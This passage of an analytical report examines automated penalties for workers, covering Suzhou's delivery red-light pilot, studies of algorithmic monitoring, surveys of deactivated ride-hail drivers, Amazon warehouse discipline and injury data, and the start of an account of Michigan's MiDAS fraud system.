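In roughly the first month, riders' red-light violations in urban Suzhou fell by 27.5% and accidents involving riders fell by 12.4%, compared with an equally long period before the launch. These are police figures from 央视新闻's *缓解骑手“时间焦虑” 外卖“红灯停表”试点满月成效显著* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster. At one delivery station, red-light running fell by 20.9% from the previous month, according to 紫牛新闻's *美团骑手恳谈会在苏州举办， “红灯停表”上线20天，闯红灯率显著下降* (2026). Teng Lei, who had worked there for ten years, used to ride through red lights when the road was clear but said he no longer needed to.

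A month is a short time, and nobody compared Suzhou with a similar city that kept the old deadlines. The police also kept penalising riders and sharing data with the platforms, so some riders may have stopped at lights because they felt watched. The new system credits waiting time only when the rider has navigation switched on. Experienced riders who know the streets often leave it off, so they can still be late because they obeyed a traffic light.

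The pilot is nevertheless important because it changed a different part of the deterrence condition. Operators usually try to raise the expected penalty for deviating, but Suzhou lowered c, the burden of complying, since riders who stop at a light no longer lose time. Shanghai has taken the more usual approach of increasing the penalty. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai initiates courier safety code to rein in traffic violations* (2025) describes a colour-coded record of each courier's traffic violations. New riders need a green code, and those with a red one may face suspension or blacklisting. If both methods reduce violations equally, Suzhou's is better for riders, because an error in it makes a rider lose a minute or two instead of a job.

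### What monitoring does to effort

Software cannot penalise people without first monitoring them, and monitoring can reduce effort by itself. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) reports a laboratory game in which a principal, whose role is like an employer's, can impose a minimum level of performance before an agent decides how much to do. Most agents did less when the principal imposed a minimum. Most of those who reacted badly said they took it as a sign of distrust.

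Control did not always leave the principal worse off, because a high enough minimum can make up for the lost goodwill. Suppose a worker would voluntarily do 25 units of work, but will do only the minimum if her employer imposes one. The employer loses 15 units by setting a minimum of 10, but gains 5 by setting a minimum of 30. A strict target can therefore benefit the employer when software measures the work well, but it does not help with the unmeasured parts of a job, where the employer still depends on goodwill.

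The result may not fully apply to apps. An agent in the game knows that the principal chose to control her, whereas a delivery app sets the same target for thousands of couriers, who may take it less personally.

On the other hand, people seem to dislike being monitored by software more than being monitored by a person. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, ran four experiments:

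- 107 people recalled times when a person or an algorithm had monitored them. Those who recalled an algorithm reported less autonomy, more criticism and a stronger intention to resist.
- 157 people came up with ideas under one kind of monitoring or the other. Those under algorithmic monitoring performed worse and criticised it more.
- 117 people did a similar task. The effects on performance and criticism appeared again, and participants under the algorithm also felt less autonomy.
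- 814 people imagined working in a call centre. Algorithmic monitoring again lowered their sense of autonomy and made them more inclined to resist.

In the call-centre experiment, some participants learned that the algorithm was meant to help them develop, and others that it was meant to evaluate them. The first explanation reduced both loss of autonomy and resistance. An employer could use this finding for software that only gives feedback, but it would be hard to use honestly for software that can suspend people, since workers would soon find out what the scores were for.

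Schlund and Zitek compared algorithms with human monitors, so their results do not show whether either is worse than no monitoring. Their participants also had little to lose. Someone who resents an algorithm during a short creative task can stop trying without consequence, but a warehouse worker with rent to pay may speed up despite resenting it. People who intend to resist may also not follow through. These experiments are better evidence about how people feel under algorithmic monitoring than about how hard they would work under threat of dismissal.

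### When people depart from an algorithm's instructions

An operator who penalises every deviation assumes that the instruction was right. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined this in warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retail group. An algorithm specified which items workers should pack in which box and in what order. Workers deviated on 5.8% of packages, and on the whole their deviations made packing slower.

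But the deviations had two causes. Sun and colleagues argue that workers sometimes had information the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. For example, a packer might see that a box is too tight for an oddly shaped item. In other cases, workers avoided an instruction because it was complicated.

Sun and colleagues then designed a new algorithm that accounted for likely deviations, and Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old or the new version. Among the packages that the new algorithm targeted, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Adapting the instructions to workers improved compliance and speed, but workers still switched boxes for almost a quarter of the targeted packages, so better instructions did not remove the need to decide how to treat deviations.

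Studies of shops and courts also give reasons to be sceptical of human judgement. Firms let managers override software because managers may have private information, as Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) explain in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, their study of a car-parts retailer. But in *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on software that tells store managers when to restock, managers delayed orders the software recommended and rushed to place orders it didn't, which the study attributes to behavioural biases. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it in bail decisions.

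*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* found that managers at one large retailer improved on the software's forecasts when historical data was scarce or uncertainty was high. They made the forecasts worse when they were under pressure from stakeholders or had incentives that conflicted with accuracy. The managers' success under uncertainty supports McLaughlin and Spiess's proposal that software should withhold recommendations when its predictions are uncertain.

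Even where deviations do harm on average, penalising all of them can be a mistake. Suppose packers deviate 1,000 times in a week, losing 20 seconds in each of 700 cases and saving 30 seconds in each of the other 300. A penalty that stopped every deviation would save 5,000 seconds overall, but a rule that stopped only the 700 harmful ones would save 14,000. The operator would do better to let workers record a reason for deviating, provided that it could tell good reasons from bad ones at a reasonable cost.

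If it could not, a blanket penalty might still be the better choice for packing boxes. The calculation is different when workers deviate to stay safe. These retail and warehouse studies measure costs in packing times, stock levels and forecast errors, and do not count injuries.

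## What penalised workers report in surveys and interviews

Most evidence on what happens to penalised workers comes from surveys and interviews, because researchers cannot ethically take away people's livelihoods to study the effects. Advocacy groups ran many of the surveys, and Uber, Lyft and Amazon dispute the results.

### Drivers who lost their accounts

*Driven Out By AI*, by the Action Center on Race and the Economy, reports a survey of 727 American drivers whom ride-hailing companies had deactivated in the previous five years. The centre was already campaigning for better appeals, and its summary does not explain how it found the drivers. Wilkins's *Uber Drivers Say They're Getting Locked Out of the App* reports that 85% had no warning and 15% were given no reason. Nearly two-thirds fell behind on their bills, and 14% faced losing their homes.

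Rideshare Drivers United's *Fired by An App* (2023) draws on a survey of 810 people who had driven for Uber or Lyft in California. The drivers' group and the Asian Law Caucus, a civil rights organisation, sent an online questionnaire to the group's members and their networks between April and July 2022, advertised it on Facebook, and had Chinese and Yemeni community organisations pass it on. They also interviewed 15 of the drivers.

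Two-thirds of the 810 drivers had lost access to an app at some point, temporarily or permanently. Of those, 30% said the company gave no reason, 18% lost their car afterwards and 12% lost their home. The most common reason given was a customer complaint, at 42%, though the report describes this figure both as a share of all deactivated drivers and as a share of those who got an explanation.

Lyft told Mission Local that the report was "flawed to its core with a predetermined conclusion". It also told The Root that the report did not reflect most drivers' experience, which is probably true. Driving was the main source of income for 81% of respondents, while in a national Pew survey cited in the report, gig work was the main source for 31% of app-based workers. Pew's figure includes gig work other than driving, but the gap is still very large. Uber similarly objected that a different survey,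 which recruited drivers through Facebook, missed part-timers, according to San Francisco Public Press.

Drivers who have lost an account also have more reason to answer questions about it, as Rideshare Drivers United concedes. Suppose a company has deactivated 1,000 of its 10,000 drivers. If 20% of the deactivated drivers respond to a survey but only 1% of the others do, 69% of the 290 respondents will have lost an account, compared with 10% of all drivers.

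The hardship figures avoid that problem because they cover only deactivated drivers. But those who lost the most may have been the most likely to respond, and some would have had money trouble anyway. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) suggests that such trouble is common. It surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas. Rideshare Drivers United found them by hiring a local worker in each of three cities to recruit others online, at restaurants and at airports. In the previous year, 95 had struggled to afford housing. Only 40 had ever lost an account, so at least 55 of the 95 had struggled without ever being deactivated.

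### How many of the penalties were wrong

Nearly half of those 40 workers said the platform eventually cleared them, which Human Rights Watch takes as a sign of a high error rate. The rate may well be high, but the figure comes from about 20 people's own accounts, and workers who feel wronged are more likely to take part in such a survey.

Measuring the share of deactivations that are mistaken would require a random sample of all deactivations, and only the companies have the full lists. Human Rights Watch asked seven of them for data, including the number of workers, pay and ratings, and none supplied any.

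Groups on both sides of this argument have a stake in it. Rideshare Drivers United has sued Uber over its appeals process, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Independent Drivers Guild dismissed a survey of deactivated New York drivers as "erroneous data" in Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers*. The Guild gets part of its funding from Uber, according to Documented's *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft’s ‘Unfair’ Driver Deactivation Practices*.

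### What counts as a reason

Uber told Wilkins that drivers always learn the reason for a deactivation, yet 15% of drivers in one survey and 30% in the other said they did not. Older cases in the surveys could explain some of the gap, since Uber says it has improved its appeals in recent years.

Drivers and companies may also disagree about what counts as a reason. In a typical notice, according to Work-Bites, the company tells the driver that a rider reported inappropriate personal questions on a certain date. A driver who carried 20 people that day may have no idea which trip the complaint concerns. Uber says it limits the detail so that the driver cannot identify the rider, and that it developed the process with women's safety advocates. The concern is serious because a driver may know where the rider lives, but it is a weaker reason for withholding the evidence from an independent reviewer,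 who could see the whole complaint without passing on the rider's name.

The surveys also can't show how much of the decision was automated. Uber (2023) says that a person reviews every case before the company bans anyone over a safety report. If so, some drivers who believe an app fired them were banned by a person, or at least with a person's formal approval.

### Complaints from passengers

When a penalty starts with a customer's complaint, the software may punish the wrong person even if it records the complaint correctly. In the California survey, 69% of drivers of colour had lost an account at some point, compared with 57% of white drivers. The gap was larger between drivers with limited English (78%) and fluent speakers (61%). Recruitment through community organisations could have affected these comparisons. But biased complaints are a plausible cause, because half of the drivers who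 reported racial bias from a customer said that the customer had also filed a complaint against them. Rideshare Drivers United adds that automatically refunding fares when riders allege misconduct rewards false complaints.

Passenger complaints can lead to penalties for drivers who follow the rules. April Granado, a driver in the San Francisco Bay Area, told Wilkins that she cancelled a ride after a passenger refused to follow child-seat laws and threatened her. She reported the incident, and days later Uber permanently closed her account. In California, 27% of surveyed drivers said they had received a low rating from a customer who refused to follow Covid rules. If these accounts are right, a driver who enforced a safety rule was more likely to be penalised than one who ignored it (q0 > q1 in the deterrence condition). A larger penalty would then have made drivers less likely to enforce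 the rule.

### Injury and pace in Amazon's warehouses

*Pain Points* (Gutelius and Pinto, 2023), the main survey of warehouse workers, used a more careful method. It reports the answers of 1,484 frontline Amazon workers at 451 sites in 42 American states. The researchers, from the University of Illinois Chicago, advertised on Facebook to people who listed Amazon as their employer or lived near its warehouses. They included a fake warehouse code in the questionnaire to catch impostors, and weighted the answers to match the gender, race and ethnicity of Amazon's workforce. If unhappy workers were more likely to respond, this weighting would not correct for it.

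Of the respondents, 41% said they had suffered an injury while working at Amazon, and 69% had taken unpaid time off in the past month because of pain or exhaustion from the job. Among workers who never felt pressure to work faster, 26% reported an injury, compared with 53% of those who felt it always or most of the time. Pressure may cause injuries, but injured workers also find it harder to keep up and may feel more pressure as a result.

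*Half of Amazon's warehouse workers are injured after just 3 years* (Day, 2023) reports on a survey of Amazon warehouse workers that a company spokesperson said was "not a 'study'" but a social media survey by groups with an ulterior motive. Its funders included Oxfam America and the pro-labour National Employment Law Project. However, the survey reached more than the company's critics. Most respondents (64%) said worker safety was a high priority at Amazon, and 61% said they could meet their targets without risking their health. When asked about the main purpose of electronic monitoring, 45% chose controlling or disciplining workers and 36% chose developing workers' skills.

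Gutelius and Pinto also compared some answers with those from a representative, industry-wide survey of hourly warehouse workers. The table shows the share of workers who said each statement was true always or most of the time.

| Statement | Amazon | All warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| Technology can tell if I am not actively working | 77% | 47% |
| Technology measures my speed in detail | 72% | 58% |
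| The company ranks my pace against my coworkers' | 58% | 46% |

Amazon probably monitors its workers more closely than its competitors, but the Facebook sample may also have attracted people who were bothered by monitoring. The comparison can't separate these explanations, and it doesn't cover discipline or injuries. The OECD's survey of managers can't replace a survey of workers, because managers can report which tools a firm uses but not how a penalty affected the worker who received it.

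An older survey, Jabsky and Obernauer's *Time Off Task*, is harder to interpret. In 2019, canvassers for a New York health and safety group questioned 142 workers at Amazon's Staten Island warehouse, and 80% felt pressure to work harder or faster. Amazon called the report "biased" and objected that it covered only about 3% of the workforce, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The small share is not a serious flaw, because a random sample of 142 people would usually come within about seven percentage points of the true figure. It matters more whether the canvassers happened to meet, or looked for, workers with complaints.

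### Gig workers in India

Interviews can show how a problem arises, but not how common it is. For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 gig workers in Delhi and Bengaluru, mostly in person, and 21 other people, including platform executives, union organisers and academics. They also observed workers in some of the small warehouses that serve delivery apps.

Some platforms ask workers for selfies to check that they are wearing the uniform and have not lent their account to someone else. One worker said he received a penalty for not wearing the company T-shirt, although he had it on in the photo. Another said a friend sometimes worked under his ID and the check did not catch it. A driver said his platform deactivates people when a customer complains about an accident, even if someone else caused it.

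The study also includes a catalogue of unfair app designs, including a one-line "policy violation" banner that gives no evidence, alongside unclear deadlines and appeals that workers can reach only after several taps. The banner is an example of bad design and does not come from the interviews, so it doesn't show how many workers receive such notices. Kumar and Narayanan propose a notice that names the clause the worker broke, shows timestamped evidence, and puts an appeal button on the same screen.

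Many of the workers thought that people made the decisions. When the researchers asked who set pay and distributed orders, workers named supervisors, store managers and "a team in Bangalore". Schlund and Zitek found that people resent algorithmic monitoring more than human monitoring, but this may not apply to these workers because it depends on knowing that an algorithm is in charge.

### How people adapt to the threat

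A penalty can change the behaviour of people who have never received one. In Texas, 65 of the 127 workers were fearful or very fearful of deactivation, although only 40 had experienced it.

Some workers respond by taking risks. A worker on Staten Island who puts goods on shelves told Jabsky and Obernauer that his quota kept him almost running for ten hours. He said that managers talked a lot about safety, but that nobody working that fast would follow the safety rules. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this effect when an employer measures speed but not care. In California, one driver put up with a couple's racist abuse because cancelling the ride would have cost him a bonus.

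Others get around the system. Fortune (2025) reports that up to 800,000 Facebook users belonged to groups where people traded driver accounts for Uber, DoorDash and similar companies. One Uber Eats account was offered for rent at $65. Renting an account lets someone skip the company's screening, and would let a deactivated driver return to work. Nobody knows how many renters are deactivated drivers, and some may never have qualified for an account. If many wrongly deactivated drivers return this way, wrongful penalties are leading people to break the rules, and companies will need still more identity checks.

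Drivers also collect evidence in case of an accusation. Several in California had dashcams, but said that the companies declined their footage. One of them, Mr Chen, said a passenger accused him of blackmail after he returned a phone the passenger had left in his car. He offered his video and their messages but lost his appeal. In Denver, Karim Sawadogo flagged down a police officer as soon as he learned that a rider had accused him of drink-driving, and went to a clinic to get a record. He said Uber locked him out for almost nine months, until he flew to its San Francisco headquarters, where an employee restored his account in about ten minutes. If that is accurate, he had the right evidence all along but couldn't get it seen by anyone with the power to act. Uber has since announced free drug tests for drivers who face permanent deactivation for drug-impaired driving, which would help some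 people in a similar position.

Some workers stop reporting problems after repeatedly failing to get help. One driver told Rideshare Drivers United that he reported bad passengers for two years, never got a reply and gave up. The ethnographer Alex Rosenblat says Uber manages workers through customer service. Workers in India constantly used chat support to cancel orders or reach customers, but found it poor at resolving penalties and deactivations. Oxfam America's *At Work and Under Watch*, which draws on interviews with warehouse workers at Amazon and Walmart, concludes that monitoring and discipline discourage workers from speaking up.

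This silence makes a company's records less reliable. If riders complain and drivers don't, the file contains only one side of each dispute, and a low number of appeals can look like satisfaction. Safety data has the same problem. About a third of the injured workers in Gutelius and Pinto's survey had not reported their injury to anyone. Most of them thought the injury wasn't serious, but a quarter feared negative consequences, and 9% didn't want to spoil a clean safety record. Those injuries are unlikely to appear in the company's official figures.

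## Discipline and injury records from Amazon warehouses

Surveys of Amazon's workers link pressure to injury, but their results depend on who chose to answer. Amazon's internal documents and the injury logs it files with the government avoid this problem but have others. The largest collection of such records is in the Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), which came out of an 18-month investigation led by Senator Bernie Sanders. The committee's majority staff interviewed 135 workers and received more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos from them. Amazon supplied 285 documents, nearly half of them training materials for first-aid staff. The report is openly hostile to Amazon, which disputes its findings, so the documents it quotes are better evidence than its conclusions.

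### How the software measures work

Many warehouse workers scan every item they handle, and Amazon uses the scans to measure their speed, including their "rate," the number of tasks they complete per hour. Workers told the Senate HELP Committee that they had to put away up to 350 items an hour, pick as many as 450 from the shelves, or seal 600 envelopes, one every six seconds.

"Takt time" is the average number of seconds between scans. One worker had to keep his average at 13 seconds or less, including time spent on toilet trips, stretching and machine faults. Another worker's card allowed her 37 seconds to pack a box, whether it held one item or thirty.

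Amazon has changed its definition of "time off task", a measure of gaps in a worker's activity. In 2020 it told members of Congress that time off task began to accrue after five unplanned minutes between scans. By 2024 the company first counted "unknown idle time", unexplained time spent inactive or logged out, and used "time off task" only for workers with more than an hour of it in a shift. A worker with 40 idle minutes might therefore have no time off task under the newer definition, but could still get a warning for the idle time.

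Each week Amazon ranks workers who do the same job in the same building by speed, and the slowest 5% may face discipline. The system covers entry-level workers who have spent at least five hours on the job that week and 160 hours at the company. If 200 packers all speed up by a tenth, ten of them are still in the slowest 5%, so under a pure ranking no particular speed protects a worker from discipline.

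In October 2020, Amazon also limited write-ups to people working at less than half the expected rate. The committee could not establish whether that limit still applied. The National Employment Law Project's *The Injury Crisis in U.S. Warehouses* (2024) cites reports that Amazon sets expected rates at the 25th percentile of recent performance. If so, a general speed-up would eventually raise the expected rate, along with any write-up threshold tied to it.

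### The warning ladder on Staten Island

The rules for time off task are clearest at JFK8, a warehouse on Staten Island, New York. Amazon's lawyers gave them to the National Labor Relations Board in 2020 to defend against a charge of retaliation, and Vice's *Internal Documents Show Amazon’s Dystopian System for Tracking Workers Every Minute* (2022) published the details. The penalty depended on the number of minutes off task in one shift and on any warnings from the previous 12 months.

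| Time off task in a shift | No earlier warning | After a first written warning | After a final warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–59 minutes | First written warning | Final written warning | Dismissal |
| 60–119 minutes | Final written warning | Final written warning | Dismissal |
| 120 minutes or more | Dismissal | Dismissal | Dismissal |

A worker could therefore be fired for three half-hours of inactive time in a year. On each shift, a manager used the software to find the "top offender", the person with the most inactive time, and asked about every gap. If that person had good reasons, the manager moved on to the next. The guidelines did not tell managers to warn everyone who passed 30 minutes, so whether 35 minutes led to a warning could depend on how much inactive time everyone else had.

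Workers had to account for the time their scanners recorded as inactive. In a sample record from 2019, the manager excused a toilet visit and an equipment fault, but not 15 minutes spent going to the wrong floor, 10 minutes talking to a colleague or 11 minutes that the worker could not remember. The unexcused time came to 36 minutes, enough for a first warning. In a real case from the same year, the scanner recorded 3 hours and 57 minutes of inactivity. The employee justified 1 hour and 12 minutes of it, almost a third, and Amazon dismissed them for the rest.

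Vice also obtained a list of 18 people whom JFK8 dismissed between 1 January and 25 February 2020 for more than two hours of time off task in a day. At that pace, the warehouse would dismiss about 117 people a year for this reason. Amazon had said that time off task and low rates together accounted for less than 1% of its terminations in 2019. If both figures were typical of JFK8, the warehouse would have terminated at least 11,700 people a year. That is more than twice its staff of roughly 4,700, a number implied by Amazon's objection to the 2019 survey there. JFK8 may have been stricter than other warehouses, or those eight weeks may have been unusual.

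Turnover data don't show how many people lose their jobs this way. NELP's *Amazon's Disposable Workers* (2020) found that annual turnover among warehouse workers in five Californian counties with Amazon warehouses rose from 38% in 2011 to 101% in 2017. Across all Californian warehouses, including Amazon's, it rose from 42% to 83%. Something about Amazon's jobs probably makes people leave sooner, but the figures combine dismissals with resignations and the end of seasonal contracts.

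### What the software decided alone

When the software flagged a worker for time off task, a manager mainly chose which minutes to excuse, and thresholds then fixed the penalty. Managers differed in what they excused. In December 2023, a worker at Amazon's warehouse in DuPont, Washington, explained that 48 idle minutes came from several trips to the toilet. According to a spreadsheet that Amazon gave the Senate HELP Committee, the manager excused 14 minutes for the walk there and back and issued a written warning for the other 34. Other entries show managers telling workers about the consequences more than ten days after the event, when few people could still reconstruct a shift minute by minute.

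Discipline for low rates seems to have been more automatic, but the accounts conflict. NELP wrote in 2020 that Amazon's software generated warning letters and discharged workers without a manager's involvement. In its 2024 report, it described a system that "automatically flags for managers" anyone below a certain percentile. The Senate committee's staff wrote that software starts the disciplinary process and sends write-ups. If the staff are right, those write-ups are automated sanctions even when a manager can later cancel them.

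The claim of automatic firing and the often-repeated figure of about 300 dismissals for low productivity at a Baltimore warehouse both go back to a 2018 Amazon document that The Verge obtained through a freedom of information request. The passages that NELP reproduces describe a standard productivity metric for all North American fulfilment centres, and one dismissal that cites targets to two decimal places. They are good evidence that Amazon dismissed people over numerical targets. But a count of dismissals doesn't show how many were wrong, how many warned workers kept their jobs, or how often a manager stepped in, and a count from one building can't give a national rate.

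Amazon has said that it does not have "fixed quotas" or require specific speeds, and it told the Senate committee that few people lose their jobs under the ranking system. The first claim may be literally true of a ranking, since the cut-off moves from week to week, but it is hard to reconcile with a whiteboard that one worker photographed, which listed an expected 600 envelopes an hour.

Some of the penalties were wrongful. The Senate HELP Committee reports that Amazon dismissed injured workers who were on approved medical leave, often because its time-tracking systems had failed.

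### Amazon's injury rate and its rivals'

American employers must record any work injury that needs more than first aid or leads to time off, lighter duties or a transfer. The injury rate is the number of these injuries per 100 full-time workers, based on hours worked. Amazon's rate looks moderate or very high depending on what it is compared with. The figures below are for 2023 and come from the Senate HELP Committee and the National Employment Law Project.

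| Warehouses | Injuries per 100 full-time workers |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 6.5 |
| All US warehouses with 1,000 or more workers | 5.4 |
| All US warehouses | 4.8 |
| TJX (owner of TJ Maxx) | 4.2 |
| Large warehouses not run by Amazon | 3.8 |
| Walmart | 2.3 |

Amazon prefers to compare its injury rate with the rate for all large warehouses, but 79% of the people who work in those warehouses are its own employees. Its rate is about 70% higher than the rate at other companies' large warehouses.

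An Amazon representative told The Nation (2024) that reporting categories are "subjective" and that competitors file injuries under different codes. If a competitor reported its most dangerous buildings as something other than warehouses, its warehouse injury rate would look too low. Amazon's rate would also look too low if the company under-recorded injuries. The Senate committee's staff suspected that it did, because its on-site first-aid clinics often delayed sending injured people to outside doctors.

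Amazon also says its injury rate has improved. Its published rate for all US operations fell from 7.6 in 2021 to 6.7 in 2022, according to Insurance Journal (2023), and in 2024 it announced a 30% improvement since 2019. However, 2019 was an unusually bad year for its warehouses, at 9.0 injuries per 100 workers. The warehouse rate fell by only about 10% from 2017 to 2023. In 2021 Amazon promised to halve its injury rate by 2025. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025), an analysis by a coalition of unions, puts the 2024 rate more than 80% above that goal.

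### Amazon's own studies of pace and injury

Injuries in Amazon's warehouses fell to about 40% below 2019 levels in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, and the company set up a team called Project Soteria to find out why. The team analysed the work of about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks, using 42 variables, including order volumes, the weight people lifted and disciplinary write-ups.

Amazon stopped monitoring rates in early March 2020 and paused write-ups for slowness about two weeks later. Soteria concluded that the pause helped reduce injuries. It also found that in some facilities a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for slowness, which the team attributed to stress and fear of dismissal. It recommended keeping the pause, but managers refused because they wanted proposals that would not slow deliveries, according to documents that the Senate HELP Committee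 obtained.

This is the most direct evidence that the penalties themselves cause injuries, but it has serious weaknesses. Amazon also gave workers unlimited unpaid time off between March and May 2020, so a statistical model can't easily separate the effect of the time off from that of the pause. An Amazon economist, Austin Nichols, later testified that the team had not controlled for confounding factors, and rejected its conclusion about the pause. Developing injuries could also explain the doubled risk, since someone whose shoulder is starting to hurt may slow down, get a write-up and only later report an injury.

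Soteria's other main finding was that every 15 extra hours of flexible time off reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%. A worker with a sore back and plenty of leave can stay at home without telling anyone at the company. Resting may prevent a worse injury, but some of the effect may be that fewer people report their injuries.

The team's later work makes its model harder to trust. When asked to find the highest picking rate that would not increase injuries, the team proposed raising the rate from 282 to 341 items an hour. This increase would have required full staffing, over 600% more unpaid time off and many more write-ups, although the team had associated write-ups with injuries in the same report.

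Another Amazon study, Project Elderwand, looked at back injuries among pickers in warehouses where robots bring the shelves to the worker. It set a safe limit of 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, while the average was 2,398. The Senate report states that keeping to the limit would reduce the risk of muscle and joint injuries by 19.1%. The number of picks would fall by the same percentage, so the estimate appears to be based on risk falling in proportion to picks. Elderwand also found that every 100 extra items raised injury risk by 0.7% to 0.9%. At that rate, the limit would prevent only about 3% to 4% of injuries, though the rate may cover other kinds of injury as well.

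Elderwand proposed enforcing the limit with software that would stop assigning work to people who were going too fast and tell them to take a break. The software would have used the same monitoring to protect workers from overwork instead of penalising them for being slow. Amazon tested how the change would affect operations and decided not to adopt it.

In 2022 Soteria recommended slowing the robots by leaving 10 to 15 seconds before each new set of shelves arrived. Amazon asked Core AI, a group of its economists and scientists, to check Soteria's analysis. Core AI found that faster workers had fewer injuries, with people averaging 250 items an hour getting hurt about half as often as those averaging 100. It suggested that slower workers might be more "frail". Amazon dropped the plan and has since cited Core AI's work as a rebuttal of Soteria.

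Core AI's comparison has the same problem as the one about write-ups, because injuries slow people down. One worker in Pennsylvania went from 212 picks an hour to 55 after hurting his shoulder. Core AI could not follow individuals over time, and acknowledged that low speeds might accompany injuries rather than cause them. It also had data on workers' actual speeds but not their targets. A strong worker may pick 250 items easily and safely, while a weaker one gets hurt rushing to reach the same target.

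### Penalties, pace or the job itself

According to Insurance Journal, Washington State's safety regulator concluded in 2021 that there was a "direct connection" between muscle and joint disorders at the DuPont warehouse and Amazon's system of monitoring and discipline. It fined the company $7,000. The state issued four such citations in 2021 and 2022, and Amazon appealed. The agency that heard the appeals overturned the citations after a trial, and by December 2024 the state was planning its own appeal.

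The evidence that the pace of work is harmful is broader than the evidence about penalties, but it is also mixed. A third internal study, from 2022, found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries in robotic warehouses, but little or none in several other types of building. In robotic warehouses, machines bring the next set of shelves whether or not the picker is ready, so pickers have less control over the pace. Injuries rose by as much as 59% during the busiest periods of 2023, according to the Strategic Organizing Center's *Same Day Injury*. Some of that increase may reflect extra staff and longer hours rather than faster work.

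Job design also affects injuries, separately from discipline. In a 2021 pilot at a warehouse in Washington, Amazon moved pickers to a different task for at least a quarter of their shift, and muscle and joint injuries fell by half. Picking slowed at first from 300 to 260 items an hour, but ended the trial above its starting level. If that result holds up, varying people's movements can prevent many injuries without a lasting loss of speed or any change in discipline. The pilot covered only one building for three months, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

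Penalties and pace are also hard to separate because penalties help enforce the pace. Workers told the Senate committee that they skipped using ladders, or lifted heavy items without help, to avoid falling behind, as the multitask theory would predict. Without the threat of discipline, they might have ignored the target.

Amazon could separate the causes of injury by randomly assigning 40 robotic warehouses to four groups: one that changes nothing, one that pauses write-ups for slow work, one that slows the robots, and one that does both. If the pause reduced injuries even where people kept working as fast, fear or stress would be the likely cause. If it reduced injuries only by slowing people down, the write-ups would be causing injuries by making people work faster. Slowing the robots while keeping the write-ups would show how much the robots contribute.

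When Amazon resumed disciplining workers for slowness in October 2020, it lowered the threshold from the slowest 5% to the slowest 3%, as Soteria had suggested, and later raised it to 5% again. Amazon did not publish the results, but its weekly injury data from around the two changes might show whether the narrower rule reduced injuries.

### Changes since 2021

In June 2021 Amazon announced that it would average time off task over a longer period. Its retail chief, Dave Clark, said the metric was meant mainly to find faulty tools and secondarily to identify underperforming workers, Insurance Journal reports. Averaging should protect people who have one bad day. Someone with 40 idle minutes on Monday and 5 on each of the next four days averages 12 minutes a day, well below the old 30-minute line. But the change did not end penalties based on one day, since the DuPont warning for 48 minutes,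 issued two and a half years later, cited a single shift.

France's data protection regulator, CNIL, objected to the measurements themselves, and in December 2023 it fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million under EU data protection law. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) explains that the company recorded scanner gaps of ten minutes or more as idle time, and shorter gaps under a separate indicator. Another indicator flagged anyone who put away an item less than 1.25 seconds after the last one. The regulator considered this monitoring excessive, partly because employees might have to justify every interruption. It also objected to the company keeping all the data for 31 days.

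Amazon replied that the idle-time measure helped it spot problems in its operations, and that the 1.25-second rule encouraged people to store goods carefully. It still offered to raise the idle-time trigger to 30 minutes and to drop the speed indicator.

Amazon appealed, and in December 2025 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, ruled that all three indicators were lawful and cut the fine to €15 million, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon’s GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*. The court accepted the idle-time indicator because it ignored pauses of under ten minutes, but found that Amazon had not justified keeping every indicator for 31 days. Deleting the data sooner limits how far back a manager can look for faults, but it can also destroy records that a worker needs for an appeal.

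By the end of 2024, four American states had passed laws requiring warehouse employers to tell workers about any quotas and the penalties for missing them. California fined Amazon nearly $6 million under its law in 2024, and the company repeated that it had no fixed quotas. How much these laws achieve could depend on what counts as a quota. An employer can easily disclose a target of 250 items an hour, but if it disciplines the slowest 5% of workers each week, nobody can know the cut-off until the week is over. A proposed federal law would go beyond disclosure by banning quotas that prevent workers from using the toilet or following safety rules.

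Researchers could test whether the state laws worked by comparing injuries at Amazon warehouses in those four states with injuries at similar ones elsewhere, before and after each law took effect. The data are public, since employers already report injuries for each building. National injury rates for 2024 can't show whether the laws worked, because they combine warehouses that the laws cover with many that they don't. The effect on dismissals would be much harder to measure, because even a Senate committee got very little information from Amazon about whom it disciplines.

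## Automated fraud penalties in Michigan and Australia

Michigan's unemployment agency had to recheck its automated fraud penalties one by one, so its system is one of the few automated sanctions with a known error rate. Nobody outside Amazon has been able to do the same for that company's penalties. Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong in a similar way to Michigan's system, on a much larger scale. The Michigan and Australian systems both kept running long after judges had begun to rule against them.

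### How a mismatch became fraud

Michigan's system, MiDAS, began operating in October 2013. A 2011 state law had shortened unemployment benefits from 26 weeks to 20 and paid for software to detect fraud, according to Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*. The state unemployment agency then cut 400 staff, a third of its workforce, Bridge Magazine reports. Recorded fraud cases rose from 7,164 in 2013 to 23,385 in 2014.

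The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* describes how the system worked:

1. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported, for example about wages.
2. It posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account or mailed it to her last known address. She had 10 days to answer online, or 14 on paper.
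3. If she didn't answer, the system recorded that she had committed fraud intentionally. Some multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if she added that she hadn't meant to mislead anyone.
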